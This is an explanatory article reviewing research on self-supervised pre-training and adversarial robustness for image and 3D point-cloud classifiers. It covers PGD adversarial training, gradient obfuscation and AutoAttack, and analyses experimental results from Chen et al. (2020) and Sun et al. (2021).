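# Self-supervised pre-training and adversarial robustness in point clouds and images

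## Adversarial training and self-supervised tasks

Self-supervised pre-training teaches a neural network from unlabelled data. The network learns a task whose answers come from the data itself, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Researchers then use human labels to train it for its intended task, usually classification. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether self-supervision makes classifiers more robust, both on images and on point clouds, which are objects or scenes represented as sets of 3D points. Point clouds come from laser scanners, stereo cameras and computer-aided design models, and self-driving cars rely on networks that process them.

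### Attack and defence as one optimisation problem

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that is close to the original x but that the model misclassifies. Experimenters limit how far x′ can be from x by setting a perturbation budget, written ε. In most of the experiments on pre-training, the attacker may change every number in the input, whether a pixel value or a point's coordinate, but none by more than ε. This limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single number.

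The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made against the current model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that researchers still use:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

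Here θ denotes the network's weights, x an input, y its correct label and 𝒟 the distribution that the pairs (x, y) come from; 𝔼 is the average over those pairs. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, which under an ℓ∞ budget contains every δ with no entry larger than ε in absolute value. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a high loss. W is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause on one input.

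The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the δ that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss small even for the worst δ. Fixing δ at zero gives ordinary training. If the loss is small for every δ in 𝒮, no permitted attack can succeed. Defending a model only against known attacks cannot guarantee this. However, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network.

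Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual approximation. It repeats this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The altered input after t steps is xᵗ. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to move each number in the input to increase the loss. The sgn function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then returns any number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. PGD increases the loss by performing gradient descent on its negative. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima.

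In *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) sample 1,024 points from each object, scale the cloud to a cube running from −1 to 1 on each axis, and set ε = 0.05. A point at (0.30, −0.20, 0.70) must then stay between 0.25 and 0.35 on the first axis, between −0.25 and −0.15 on the second, and between 0.65 and 0.75 on the third. If the gradient's signs are (+, −, +) at every step, the first step of 0.01 moves the point to (0.31, −0.21, 0.71), and the fifth moves it to (0.35, −0.25, 0.75), a corner of its permitted box. The sixth and seventh steps would each move it to (0.36, −0.26, 0.76), but the projection returns it to the corner each time.

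The training attack starts from a random position inside the box and takes seven steps, which together cover at most 0.07 on each axis. That is enough to reach the limit from the original position, but not to cross from one corner to the opposite one, a distance of 0.10 on each axis, so some training examples fall short of the worst case. For testing, Sun and colleagues use 200 steps of 0.005, enough to cross the box ten times.

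The usual budget for images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel. That is about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues call this similar to their point-cloud budget of 0.05, and the two are close as shares of the available range, at 3.1% for pixels and 2.5% for coordinates. The attacker also controls the same number of values in two common settings, since 1,024 points with three coordinates each and a 32 × 32 colour image both have 3,072. The budgets differ more in how they affect human recognition. An image altered by 8/255 looks much like the original, whereas Sun and colleagues chose 0.05 because clouds altered that much are at the edge of what people still recognise correctly. A robust accuracy of 50% on point clouds is therefore not equivalent to 50% on images.

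An attacker can also delete points from a cloud or add new ones. Sun and colleagues test both, but they treat shifting as the main threat because they found it the most powerful.

### How far to trust a robustness figure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ordinarily trained network scored 94% on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0% under PGD. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but usually lowers clean accuracy by some amount. TRADES, a widely used variant from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), balances the two with one loss term for clean accuracy and another that pushes the decision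 boundary away from the data.

An attack can fail because it is weak, even when adversarial examples exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and many published defences scored well because they were tested with weak attacks. The most common reason these attacks fail is a hidden, or "obfuscated", gradient. PGD needs a gradient that points towards higher loss. A defence that passes the input through a non-differentiable filter, adds randomness, or runs a very long chain of computations can make the gradient useless to PGD without removing the adversarial examples.

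Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They then built attacks suited to each type of defence. For a non-differentiable filter, they ran the network forwards as normal but used a smooth approximation of the filter to compute the gradient. For a random defence, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, four of the defences on their own fell to between 0% and 9% robust accuracy. Mądry's adversarial training kept 47%, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of hidden gradients in it.

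An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs for defences that have not been tested with one, such as a one-step attack outperforming a many-step attack, or an attack still failing with an unlimited budget. Other researchers turned the list into a pass-or-fail test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a mistake because the signs do not catch every case of gradient obfuscation.

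Plain PGD can also fail when the defender does nothing to obstruct it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but brings its probability for the correct class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. The paper proposes AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only repeated queries to the model, without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy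 was lower than the published figure for all but two of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. It cannot replace adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues say that nobody can automate these attacks, and they break thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to attack them adaptively. Sun and colleagues note that adaptive attacks had also defeated several earlier defences for 3D point clouds, so they build on adversarial training.

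### Pretext tasks

Rotation prediction is the simplest of the self-supervised tasks. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train a network to predict the rotation. They argue that a network can do this well only if it has learned to find the object, recognise its type and relate its pose to the way such objects usually appear in photographs. Flipping and transposing the pixel grid produces these rotations without the faint resampling artifacts that would reveal the rotation.

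An object can be turned in many more ways in three dimensions than in two. *Self-Supervised Learning of Point Clouds via Orientation Estimation* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) points an object's upward axis in one of K directions and trains a network to predict which one. With K = 6, these are the two directions along each axis, and K = 18 adds the twelve halfway between neighbouring axes. The network picked the right direction 99.8% of the time with six choices, 89.0% with 18 and 1.6% with 100. The features most useful for classification came from 18 or 32 choices, where the task was neither too easy nor too hard. The method assumes that all the objects start out upright and facing the same way, as they do in curated collections of design models.

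The jigsaw task differs more between the two kinds of data. For images, Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut a square into nine tiles and shuffle them. Nine tiles allow 362,880 orders, so they choose about 1,000 in advance, and the network makes a single prediction for the whole image of which one was used. Much of their effort went into blocking shortcuts. A network can match tiles by colour or by lines that cross their edges without learning anything about objects, so they left random gaps between tiles and altered the colours.

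Sauder and Sievers (2019), in *Self-Supervised Deep Learning on Point Clouds by Reconstructing Space*, divide the space around an object into k slices along each axis, which gives k³ cubes, or 27 when k = 3. They label every point with the cube it came from, shuffle the cubes, and train the network to recover the labels. For a cloud of 1,024 points, the network makes 1,024 predictions, each a choice among 27 cubes. The point from the earlier example, (0.30, −0.20, 0.70), lies in the middle slice on the first two axes and the top slice on the third. If the shuffle sends its cube to the lowest corner, the point lands at about (−0.37, −0.87, −0.63), but the correct answer is still "middle, middle, top". The point has then moved 1.33 along the third axis, more than twenty-five times the attacker's budget. Sauder and Sievers took no precautions against shortcuts because they thought point clouds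 do not offer the ones that cause problems with images.

In autoencoding, an encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that list. For images, the loss can compare the input and the reconstruction pixel by pixel. A point cloud has no fixed order of points, so a common substitute is the Chamfer distance, which matches each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud and adds up the distances. Sun and colleagues use it with the *FoldingNet* decoder (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2017), which bends a flat grid to fit the object's surface.

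Contrastive learning is one of two newer families of self-supervised tasks that now dominate. It makes two altered views of each input, for example by cropping and recolouring an image, and trains the network to give them similar representations while keeping those of different inputs apart. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) uses the other images in the same training batch as the different inputs.

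Masked image modelling hides part of an image and trains the network to predict it. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen et al., 2021) hides 75% of the patches, because when fewer are hidden, the network can fill them in from neighbouring patches without understanding much of the scene. *Masked Autoencoders for Point Cloud Self-supervised Learning* (Pang, Wang et al., 2022) applies the same approach to irregular patches of points.

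*Representation Learning for Point Cloud Understanding* (2025) divides current methods for point clouds into those based on reconstruction and those that compare representations. Rotation prediction fits neither group neatly, which suggests how much practice has changed since the robustness experiments of 2020 and 2021.

### The order of training

A network in these experiments has a backbone, which turns the input into features, and a head, a few layers that turn the features into an answer. After pre-training, researchers discard the pretext-task head, attach a new one for classification and begin fine-tuning.

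Either pre-training or fine-tuning can include an attacker. Standard pre-training uses unaltered inputs. Adversarial pre-training keeps the min-max objective but replaces L with the pretext loss, so it needs no human labels. For example, the attacker perturbs a rotated chair so that the network misjudges the rotation, and the network trains on the perturbed chair. Standard fine-tuning uses clean labelled inputs, while adversarial fine-tuning is adversarial training that starts from the pre-trained weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pre-trained networks, estimates that adversarial fine-tuning with a ten-step attack takes about ten times as much compute as standard fine-tuning, so pre-training would be useful even if it only shortened this stage.

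Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while partial fine-tuning freezes the pre-trained part, which varies in size. Chen, Liu and colleagues pre-train the first three blocks of a standard image network and train the rest with labels. In the 2025 benchmark, partial fine-tuning trains only a single linear layer on top of the pre-trained network. Partial fine-tuning tests more directly whether the pre-trained features are robust, since full fine-tuning can overwrite them.

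Chen, Liu and colleagues combine each of three kinds of pre-training (none, standard, adversarial) with each of these fine-tuning options. The most important comparison for judging the value of pre-training is between adversarial fine-tuning from pre-trained weights and adversarial training of the same network from random weights, under the same attack. Comparing with an ordinary network instead would attribute the effect of adversarial training to pre-training.

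Joint training drops the separate stages. One backbone carries both heads from the start, and the network minimises the sum

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L_{\text{class}}(x+\delta,\,y)\right] + \lambda\, L_{\text{pretext}}(x_t,\,y_t)$$

where xₜ is the rotated or scrambled copy of the input, yₜ is its self-made label, and λ sets the weight of the pretext task. This is the form that Sun and colleagues use, with λ = 1. Their attacker works only against the classification loss, so the backbone has to handle perturbed objects in their normal position and unperturbed objects in pieces at the same time.

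## The case for pre-training first, from images

In 2020, Chen and colleagues argued for pre-training a network before adversarial training. They started from two drawbacks of adversarial training. A network needs many more examples to learn robust classification than ordinary classification, and each weight update takes longer because the attack has to run first. In ordinary training, a network with self-supervised pre-training learns a new task faster and with fewer labels. Chen and colleagues asked whether starting adversarial training from pre-trained weights would also shorten training and make the network more robust.

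Their results on CIFAR-10 suggest that pre-training improves robustness. Adversarial training from random weights gave a robust accuracy of 47.22%. Starting from pre-trained weights raised this by 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the pretext task and on whether the pre-training included an attacker. Clean accuracy also rose in five of the six cases. Fine-tuning took 45 to 60 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 99 for training from random weights. The pre-training used the same images as the fine-tuning, without their labels, so extra data cannot explain the gain.

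### Eight combinations of pre-training and fine-tuning

These experiments use ResNet-50v2, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Pre-training covers only its first three blocks, and the remaining layers start from random values. Partial fine-tuning then freezes the pre-trained blocks.

The three pretext tasks are rotation prediction, the jigsaw task and Selfie. Selfie hides some patches of an image and has the network pick, from several candidates, the patch that belongs in a given gap. It adapts the fill-in-the-blank training of the language model BERT to images.

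The attack is PGD, with 10 steps during training and 20 during testing, each of size 2/255. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 8/225, probably a misprint for the usual 8/255. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2021) gives 8/255 for the same experiments. All robust accuracies come from the full test set of 10,000 images.

Chen and colleagues report eight of the twelve possible combinations of pre-training and fine-tuning. They leave out partial fine-tuning for networks without pre-training, where the frozen blocks would be random, and for networks with standard pre-training. Each cell below gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. The first two rows involve no pretext task, so their results are the same in all three columns.

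| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, standard | 0.00 (94.24) | 0.00 (94.24) | 0.00 (94.24) |
| None | Full, adversarial | 47.22 (84.72) | 47.22 (84.72) | 47.22 (84.72) |
| Standard | Full, standard | 0.00 (95.09) | 0.00 (95.45) | 0.00 (93.93) |
| Standard | Full, adversarial | 50.42 (85.56) | 50.95 (86.66) | 50.94 (85.18) |
| Adversarial | Partial, standard | 6.30 (78.93) | 18.22 (86.83) | 2.68 (80.47) |
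| Adversarial | Partial, adversarial | 37.65 (74.30) | 45.10 (82.32) | 32.59 (72.76) |
| Adversarial | Full, standard | 0.00 (94.69) | 0.00 (94.79) | 0.00 (93.06) |
| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 51.05 (86.02) | 50.40 (85.66) | 49.61 (84.50) |

### Where the robustness comes from

Most of the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial training without any pre-training classifies 4,722 of the 10,000 attacked images correctly, and the best pre-trained network classifies 5,105. Pre-training without adversarial fine-tuning is far less effective. Even after fully adversarial pre-training, robust accuracy fell to zero when all the weights were then trained on clean labelled images, because the loss on clean images does nothing to preserve robust features.

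Attacking the pretext task during pre-training made little difference to robust accuracy once adversarial fine-tuning had updated every weight. Compared with standard pre-training, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy by 0.63 points for Selfie, but lowered it by 0.55 for Rotation and 1.33 for Jigsaw. Average robust accuracy across the three tasks was 50.8% with standard pre-training and 50.4% with adversarial pre-training. Chen and colleagues emphasise the 3.83-point gain from adversarial pre-training with Selfie, but standard pre-training with the same task gave a gain of 3.20 points. Standard pre-training also takes much less compute per epoch because it needs no attack.

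The differences between the two kinds of pre-training are also small enough to be noise. The table gives one figure for each combination, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. For Jigsaw with adversarial pre-training and full adversarial fine-tuning, the table gives a robust accuracy of 49.61%, but the paper gives 48.83% elsewhere. This 0.78-point discrepancy is larger than the benefit of making Selfie pre-training adversarial. The gain of about three points over no pre-training is better supported, since some gain appears for all three tasks and both kinds of pre-training.

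Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial pre-training mainly speeds up adversarial fine-tuning, which then takes between 46 and 50 epochs. However, fine-tuning was just as fast after standard pre-training with Rotation (45 epochs) and Jigsaw (46), and slower only with Selfie (60). Most of the saving therefore comes from pre-training itself, not from making it adversarial. These counts exclude the pre-training epochs.

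The results with frozen blocks are the best evidence that adversarial pre-training creates some robust features. After adversarial pre-training on rotations, a network whose remaining layers were trained only on clean images had a robust accuracy of 18.22%. None of its layers had been trained on adversarial examples made to cause a wrong class label, so this robustness must have carried over from the pretext task. The robustness was much weaker when the pretext task was Selfie or Jigsaw.

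Adversarial training of the remaining layers raised robust accuracy to between 32.59% and 45.10%. The highest figure is still below the 47.22% that the same network reached without pre-training. Features that withstand attacks on rotation prediction evidently help robust classification, but they do not replace features trained against attacks on the class label.

It is harder to know how much of the 45.10% came from the attack during pre-training, because testing this requires frozen blocks from standard pre-training, which is one of the four missing combinations. In the closest substitute, Chen and colleagues replaced adversarial pre-training with random smoothing, a defence that uses random noise instead of a deliberate attack. With those blocks frozen and the rest adversarially trained, robust accuracy was 34.23% for Rotation, 30.57% for Selfie and 33.84% for Jigsaw. Pre-training with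 a deliberate attack gave robust accuracy about 11 points higher than noise for Rotation and seven points higher for Selfie, but slightly lower for Jigsaw.

With full adversarial fine-tuning, these large differences disappeared. Pre-training with noise gave 50.23% for Selfie and 51.25% for Rotation, about the same as pre-training with an attack or with clean images. (All three numbers for Jigsaw with noise are identical to those for standard pre-training, so they may be a copying error.) The robustness of the pre-trained features seems to matter only if later training doesn't change them.

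Chen and colleagues prefer Selfie and Rotation to Jigsaw, the opposite of the ranking in the point-cloud experiments. The frozen-block results support this preference more strongly than the results after full fine-tuning, where the differences were small. They also tested the networks against 12 kinds of attack not used in training. Among the fully fine-tuned networks, Selfie did best and Jigsaw worst, and the Rotation network did better on all 12 than one trained jointly on rotation and classification.

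### Combining the three tasks

The three adversarially pre-trained and fine-tuned networks have similar robust accuracies, but they don't all fail on the same inputs. Chen and colleagues found this with transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples against one network and tries them on another. Examples made against the Selfie network caused errors on 48.95% of test images when used on that network, but only 38.92% on the Rotation network and 38.96% on the Jigsaw network. Error rates for the other pairings were between 36.65% and 39.56%.

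These figures count every wrong answer, including images that the target network would misclassify even without an attack. The Rotation network misclassifies 14.34% of clean images, so the transferred attack probably added only about 25 percentage points to its error rate. An attack made directly against it added about 35.

The two networks tested on the Selfie examples had almost identical error rates, but at least 14% of the examples that fooled either network fooled only one of them. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that each pretext task leaves different weaknesses, and they tried two ways of combining the tasks.

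The simpler way is to fine-tune all three networks separately and average their predictions. An attack then succeeds only if one perturbation pushes the average to a wrong class, and a perturbation that makes one network misclassify an image may leave the other two still giving the right class a high probability. This ensemble reached a clean accuracy of 86.04% and a robust accuracy of 54.64%, which was 3.59 points higher than the best single network and 7.42 points higher than adversarial training from random weights. Ensembles of two networks reached robust accuracies between 53.08% and 53.83%.

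The ensemble needs more computation than a single network. Fine-tuning took 144 epochs in total, against 99 for the baseline, and every prediction requires running three networks. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the pretext tasks. Earlier researchers had found that ensembles improve robustness without self-supervision, and networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also make different mistakes. The natural control would be to average three adversarially trained networks with no pre-training, but the ensembles in the main results contain only pre-trained ones.

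*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, has since used AutoAttack to put the ensemble at 51.56% under a budget of 8/255, which is 3.08 points below the earlier figure. A drop of this size is ordinary for adversarial training and does not suggest that the ensemble works by hiding its gradients. Croce and Hein found a drop of 3.00 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, for the CIFAR-10 model from the original work on PGD training. But the ensemble's drop is about as large as the whole benefit of pre-training in the main table, so that benefit depends on PGD overestimating the robustness of pre-trained and other networks by similar amounts.

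The same ranking contains a single adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another group, which scores 49.25%, only 2.31 points below the three-network ensemble. A larger network whose pre-training used labels scores 54.92%. The highest entry, from 2024, is much larger still and scores 73.71%. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of self-supervision, but their scores show that 54.64% is no longer notable robustness for CIFAR-10.

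The second way of combining the tasks happens during pre-training and produces a single network. One backbone feeds three heads, one for each pretext task, and the attacker makes a separate perturbation for each task. Chen and colleagues add a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, to make the three tasks vulnerable to different perturbations:

$$g = \log\det\left(G^{\top}G\right)$$

Each column of G is the gradient of one task's loss with respect to the input, scaled to length one. The entries of GᵀG are then the cosines of the angles between the gradients. For two tasks whose gradients have cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c². If the gradients point in nearly the same direction, with c = 0.9, g is log 0.19, or about −1.66. If they are at right angles, c is zero and g reaches its maximum of zero.

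Orthogonal gradients are useful because a small step along one task's gradient raises that task's loss but leaves the others almost unchanged. An attacker then has no single direction that damages all three tasks efficiently. (The published formula adds g to a loss that the network minimises, which would push the gradients together. Since the stated aim is to push them apart, the sign is probably a misprint.)

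Without the regulariser, pre-training on all three tasks gave a robust accuracy of 49.53% after adversarial fine-tuning, lower than Selfie or Rotation alone. Adding the regulariser raised this to 52.22%, 1.17 points above the best network pre-trained on a single task. However, clean accuracy was 83.00%, about three points lower than with Selfie alone and lower than with no pre-training. Averaging three finished networks was better on both measures, but took about three times as much computation as running one.

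### More unlabelled images

Chen and colleagues tested whether adding unlabelled images would make pre-training help more, using images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used 30,000, 50,000 or 150,000 images of CIFAR-10's ten classes for adversarial pre-training, and then fine-tuned every network on CIFAR-10.

With full adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 49.64% after pre-training on 30,000 images, 49.66% on 50,000 and 50.61% on 150,000. Clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Chen and colleagues describe this as steady growth and suggest that collecting more images could keep improving robustness almost for free.

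The evidence for that is thin. Five times as many images added 0.97 points, barely more than the 0.78-point discrepancy between the two Jigsaw figures, and nearly all of the increase came in the last step. Even the network pre-trained on 150,000 images was no more robust than some of those pre-trained on CIFAR-10 alone. With the pre-trained blocks frozen, robust accuracy hardly changed (30.00%, 30.42% and 30.24%), although clean accuracy rose from 65.65% to 67.73%. The extra images seem to have improved the features more for ordinary classification than for robust classification. Unlabelled images are easy to collect, but running an attack on each of them in every epoch of pre-training takes a lot of computation.

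### Later tests of the same idea

Two other experiments, both on the smaller ResNet-18, found less benefit from adversarial pre-training when all the labels were available. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the original work, used Selfie as a baseline for a newer method and fine-tuned with the TRADES variant of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial pre-training with Selfie raised robust accuracy only from 49.36% to 49.83%. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer examples of each of its 100 classes, robust accuracy rose from 23.07% to 24.75%, and clean accuracy rose by more than five points.

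Kucer and colleagues pre-trained networks with rotation prediction against attacks under either an ℓ∞ budget, as in the original experiments, or an ℓ2 budget, which limits the length of the whole perturbation vector. They then adversarially trained each network against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 44.01% with no pre-training, 43.70% after ℓ∞ pre-training and 45.91% after ℓ2 pre-training.

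The closest match to the original design therefore showed no benefit at the standard budget. Kucer and colleagues describe their results as a boost like the one Chen and colleagues found, but this is true only of the ℓ2 version. Their baseline also varies, from 44.01% here to 44.69% in another comparison. The loss of 0.31 points is well within that variation, but the gain of 1.90 points is outside it.

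Both experiments weaken the case for attacking the pretext task, which was already the weaker part of the original evidence. Neither includes standard pre-training with a pretext task, so they don't show whether the gain of more than three points from standard pre-training would hold with a smaller network or with TRADES.

Pre-training helped more when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues also tested semi-supervised training, in which a network learns from a few labelled images and predicts labels for the rest, before adversarial training on all of them. With labels for 10% of CIFAR-10, starting from Selfie weights left robust accuracy at about 50.4%. With labels for only 1%, the Selfie weights raised robust accuracy from 30.46% to 37.75% and clean accuracy from 41.88% to 53.54%. This fits the original motivation, since pre-training should help most when labelled examples are the limiting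 factor. Part of the gain may come from more accurate predicted labels, because the network that predicts them also starts from the pre-trained weights.

More recently, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied adversarial pre-training to larger datasets and to masked image modelling, a successor of Selfie's fill-in task. Their method, *MIMIR*, pre-trains vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on adversarially perturbed images. The method penalises mutual information between the adversarial example and the network's internal representation of it, which limits how much of the perturbed input the representation can retain. They report gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-1K, and on ImageNet-1K the method outperformed the best earlier results from adversarial training.

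## The case for pre-training first, from point clouds

In 2021, Sun and colleagues ran a comparison on point clouds similar to the one Chen and colleagues had run on images. They pre-trained three networks on three pretext tasks, fine-tuned them with adversarial training, and compared them with the same networks trained adversarially from random weights. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-aided design models in 40 classes, the best pre-training raised the robust accuracy of PointNet from 37.9% to 52.1%, of DGCNN from 62.0% to 67.4% and of PCT from 49.1% to 51.3%. On images, pre-training on a single task had raised robust accuracy by at most 3.8 points. The case for pre-training is therefore stronger on point clouds, but the benefit depends heavily on the network.

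### How the networks combine points

Each network computes a list of features for every point and then pools them, summarising each feature across the whole cloud, usually by taking its highest value. The resulting 1,024 numbers describe the object and don't depend on the order of the points. A small classification head turns them into a score for each class. The networks differ in how much the points influence one another before pooling.

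PointNet processes every point separately. Its basic layer is

$$x_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_p\, x_i)$$

where xᵢ holds the features of point i (at first, its three coordinates), θₚ is a set of weights that all points share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The points meet only in the pooling.

DGCNN, short for Dynamic Graph CNN, is a convolutional network. Its layer, called EdgeConv, also uses the 20 nearest neighbours of each point, written 𝒩(i):

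$$x_i' = \max_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\theta_q (x_j - x_i) + \theta_p\, x_i\big)$$

The difference xⱼ − xᵢ gives a neighbour's position relative to the point, so the layer can respond to the shape of the nearby surface. The network takes the maximum separately for each feature. DGCNN stacks several of these layers, which gradually brings in information from further away.

The Point Cloud Transformer (PCT) relies on attention. An attention layer replaces each point's features with a weighted mixture of all points' features, using weights it computes from those features. A single layer therefore lets every point affect every other. The version that Sun and colleagues use has two EdgeConv layers with 32 neighbours, followed by four attention layers.

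Sun and colleagues had to alter the original designs to make adversarial training stable. PointNet contained small sub-networks that transform the whole cloud at once, so an attack on the transformation disturbed every feature. PCT grouped its points around a sample of anchor points, and the sample changed whenever the attack moved the cloud. Removing these parts and changing the learning-rate schedule raised robust accuracy on ModelNet40 from 33.6% to 37.9% for PointNet and from 44.2% to 49.1% for PCT. DGCNN's robust accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.0%. For PCT, the adjustments raised robust accuracy by more than twice as much as the best pre-training did afterwards. They also make the comparison fairer, since pre-training had to improve on a well-tuned baseline.

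The attacks in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) succeeded every time against earlier point-cloud defences. The paper also reports that fixed pooling, such as taking the maximum, generally weakens adversarial training.

### Shifting, dropping and adding points

The main attack uses PGD to shift points by up to 0.05 on each coordinate, with seven steps during training and 200 during testing. The other two attacks are limited to deleting or adding 100 points in a cloud of 1,024, because Sun and colleagues expected larger changes to be easy to detect.

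Deleting a point has no gradient, so the dropping attack uses a substitute. A point moved to the centre of an object no longer marks its surface, and the attack estimates the effect of deleting a point from the effect of moving it inwards. Each point gets the score

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\; r_i^{2}$$

where rᵢ is its distance from the cloud's median point. The score is high if moving the point inwards would raise the loss. The factor rᵢ² favours points far from the centre, so a point at a distance of 0.8 scores four times as high as one at 0.4 with the same gradient. In testing, the attacker deletes the five highest-scoring points, recalculates the scores and repeats until 100 points are gone. The training version deletes 14 at a time, which is quicker but weaker.

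The adding attack copies 100 of the object's points and gives each copy a random offset of up to 0.05. PGD then moves only the copies, within the same budget.

Shifting points lowers accuracy far more than dropping or adding them. After ordinary training, the three networks correctly classified 0.3% to 3.2% of ModelNet40 objects under shifting, 66.6% to 75.5% under dropping, and 52.6% to 78.6% under adding.

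### The design of the comparison

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on ModelNet10, which has ten classes of design models, and on ScanObjectNN, which has 15 classes of objects cut from scans of real indoor scenes. The scanned objects are harder to classify because they include background clutter and have missing parts.

The three pretext tasks come in seven versions. Rotation prediction uses 6 or 18 directions, and the jigsaw task uses 27 or 64 cubes. In autoencoding, the decoder starts from a flat grid, a sphere or a random cloud and folds it into the object. Each version is used for both standard and adversarial pre-training, so every network has 14 starting points on each dataset. In total, the experiment contains 126 pre-trained and fine-tuned networks.

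In adversarial pre-training with rotation or jigsaw tasks, the attacker raises the pretext loss directly. For autoencoding, Sun and colleagues use an attacker that tries to change the encoder's output as much as possible, because only the encoder is needed later for classification. The network learns to keep that output stable while still reconstructing clean clouds.

All 126 networks then go through full adversarial fine-tuning. The experiments don't include standard or partial fine-tuning, so they show whether pre-training provides a better starting point but not whether the pre-trained features are robust on their own. Pre-training and fine-tuning each take 250 epochs, so there is no reduction in training time like the one reported for images.

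### Gains over adversarial training alone

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under the 200-step shifting attack. The average covers all 14 starting points.

| Dataset | Network | No pre-training | Average with pre-training | Best with pre-training | Best pretext task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 37.9 | 48.6 | 52.1 | Adversarial jigsaw |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 62.0 | 63.7 | 67.4 | Standard jigsaw |
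| ModelNet40 | PCT | 49.1 | 50.5 | 51.3 | Adversarial jigsaw |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 23.7 | 24.9 | 25.5 | Jigsaw (both kinds) and standard autoencoding |
| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 30.9 | 36.2 | 41.3 | Adversarial jigsaw |
| ScanObjectNN | PCT | 20.5 | 24.0 | 28.7 | Adversarial rotation |
| ModelNet10 | PointNet | 79.7 | 80.2 | 80.8 | Standard autoencoding |
| ModelNet10 | DGCNN | 86.3 | 87.6 | 90.5 | Adversarial jigsaw |
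| ModelNet10 | PCT | 80.0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | Adversarial jigsaw |

Robust accuracy was higher with pre-training in 117 of the 126 cases, lower in eight and unchanged in one. That consistency is better evidence than the largest gains, because Sun and colleagues picked the best networks after seeing the test results, which favours lucky runs. For DGCNN on ModelNet40, the best starting point gained 5.4 points, but the average gain across starting points was only 1.7.

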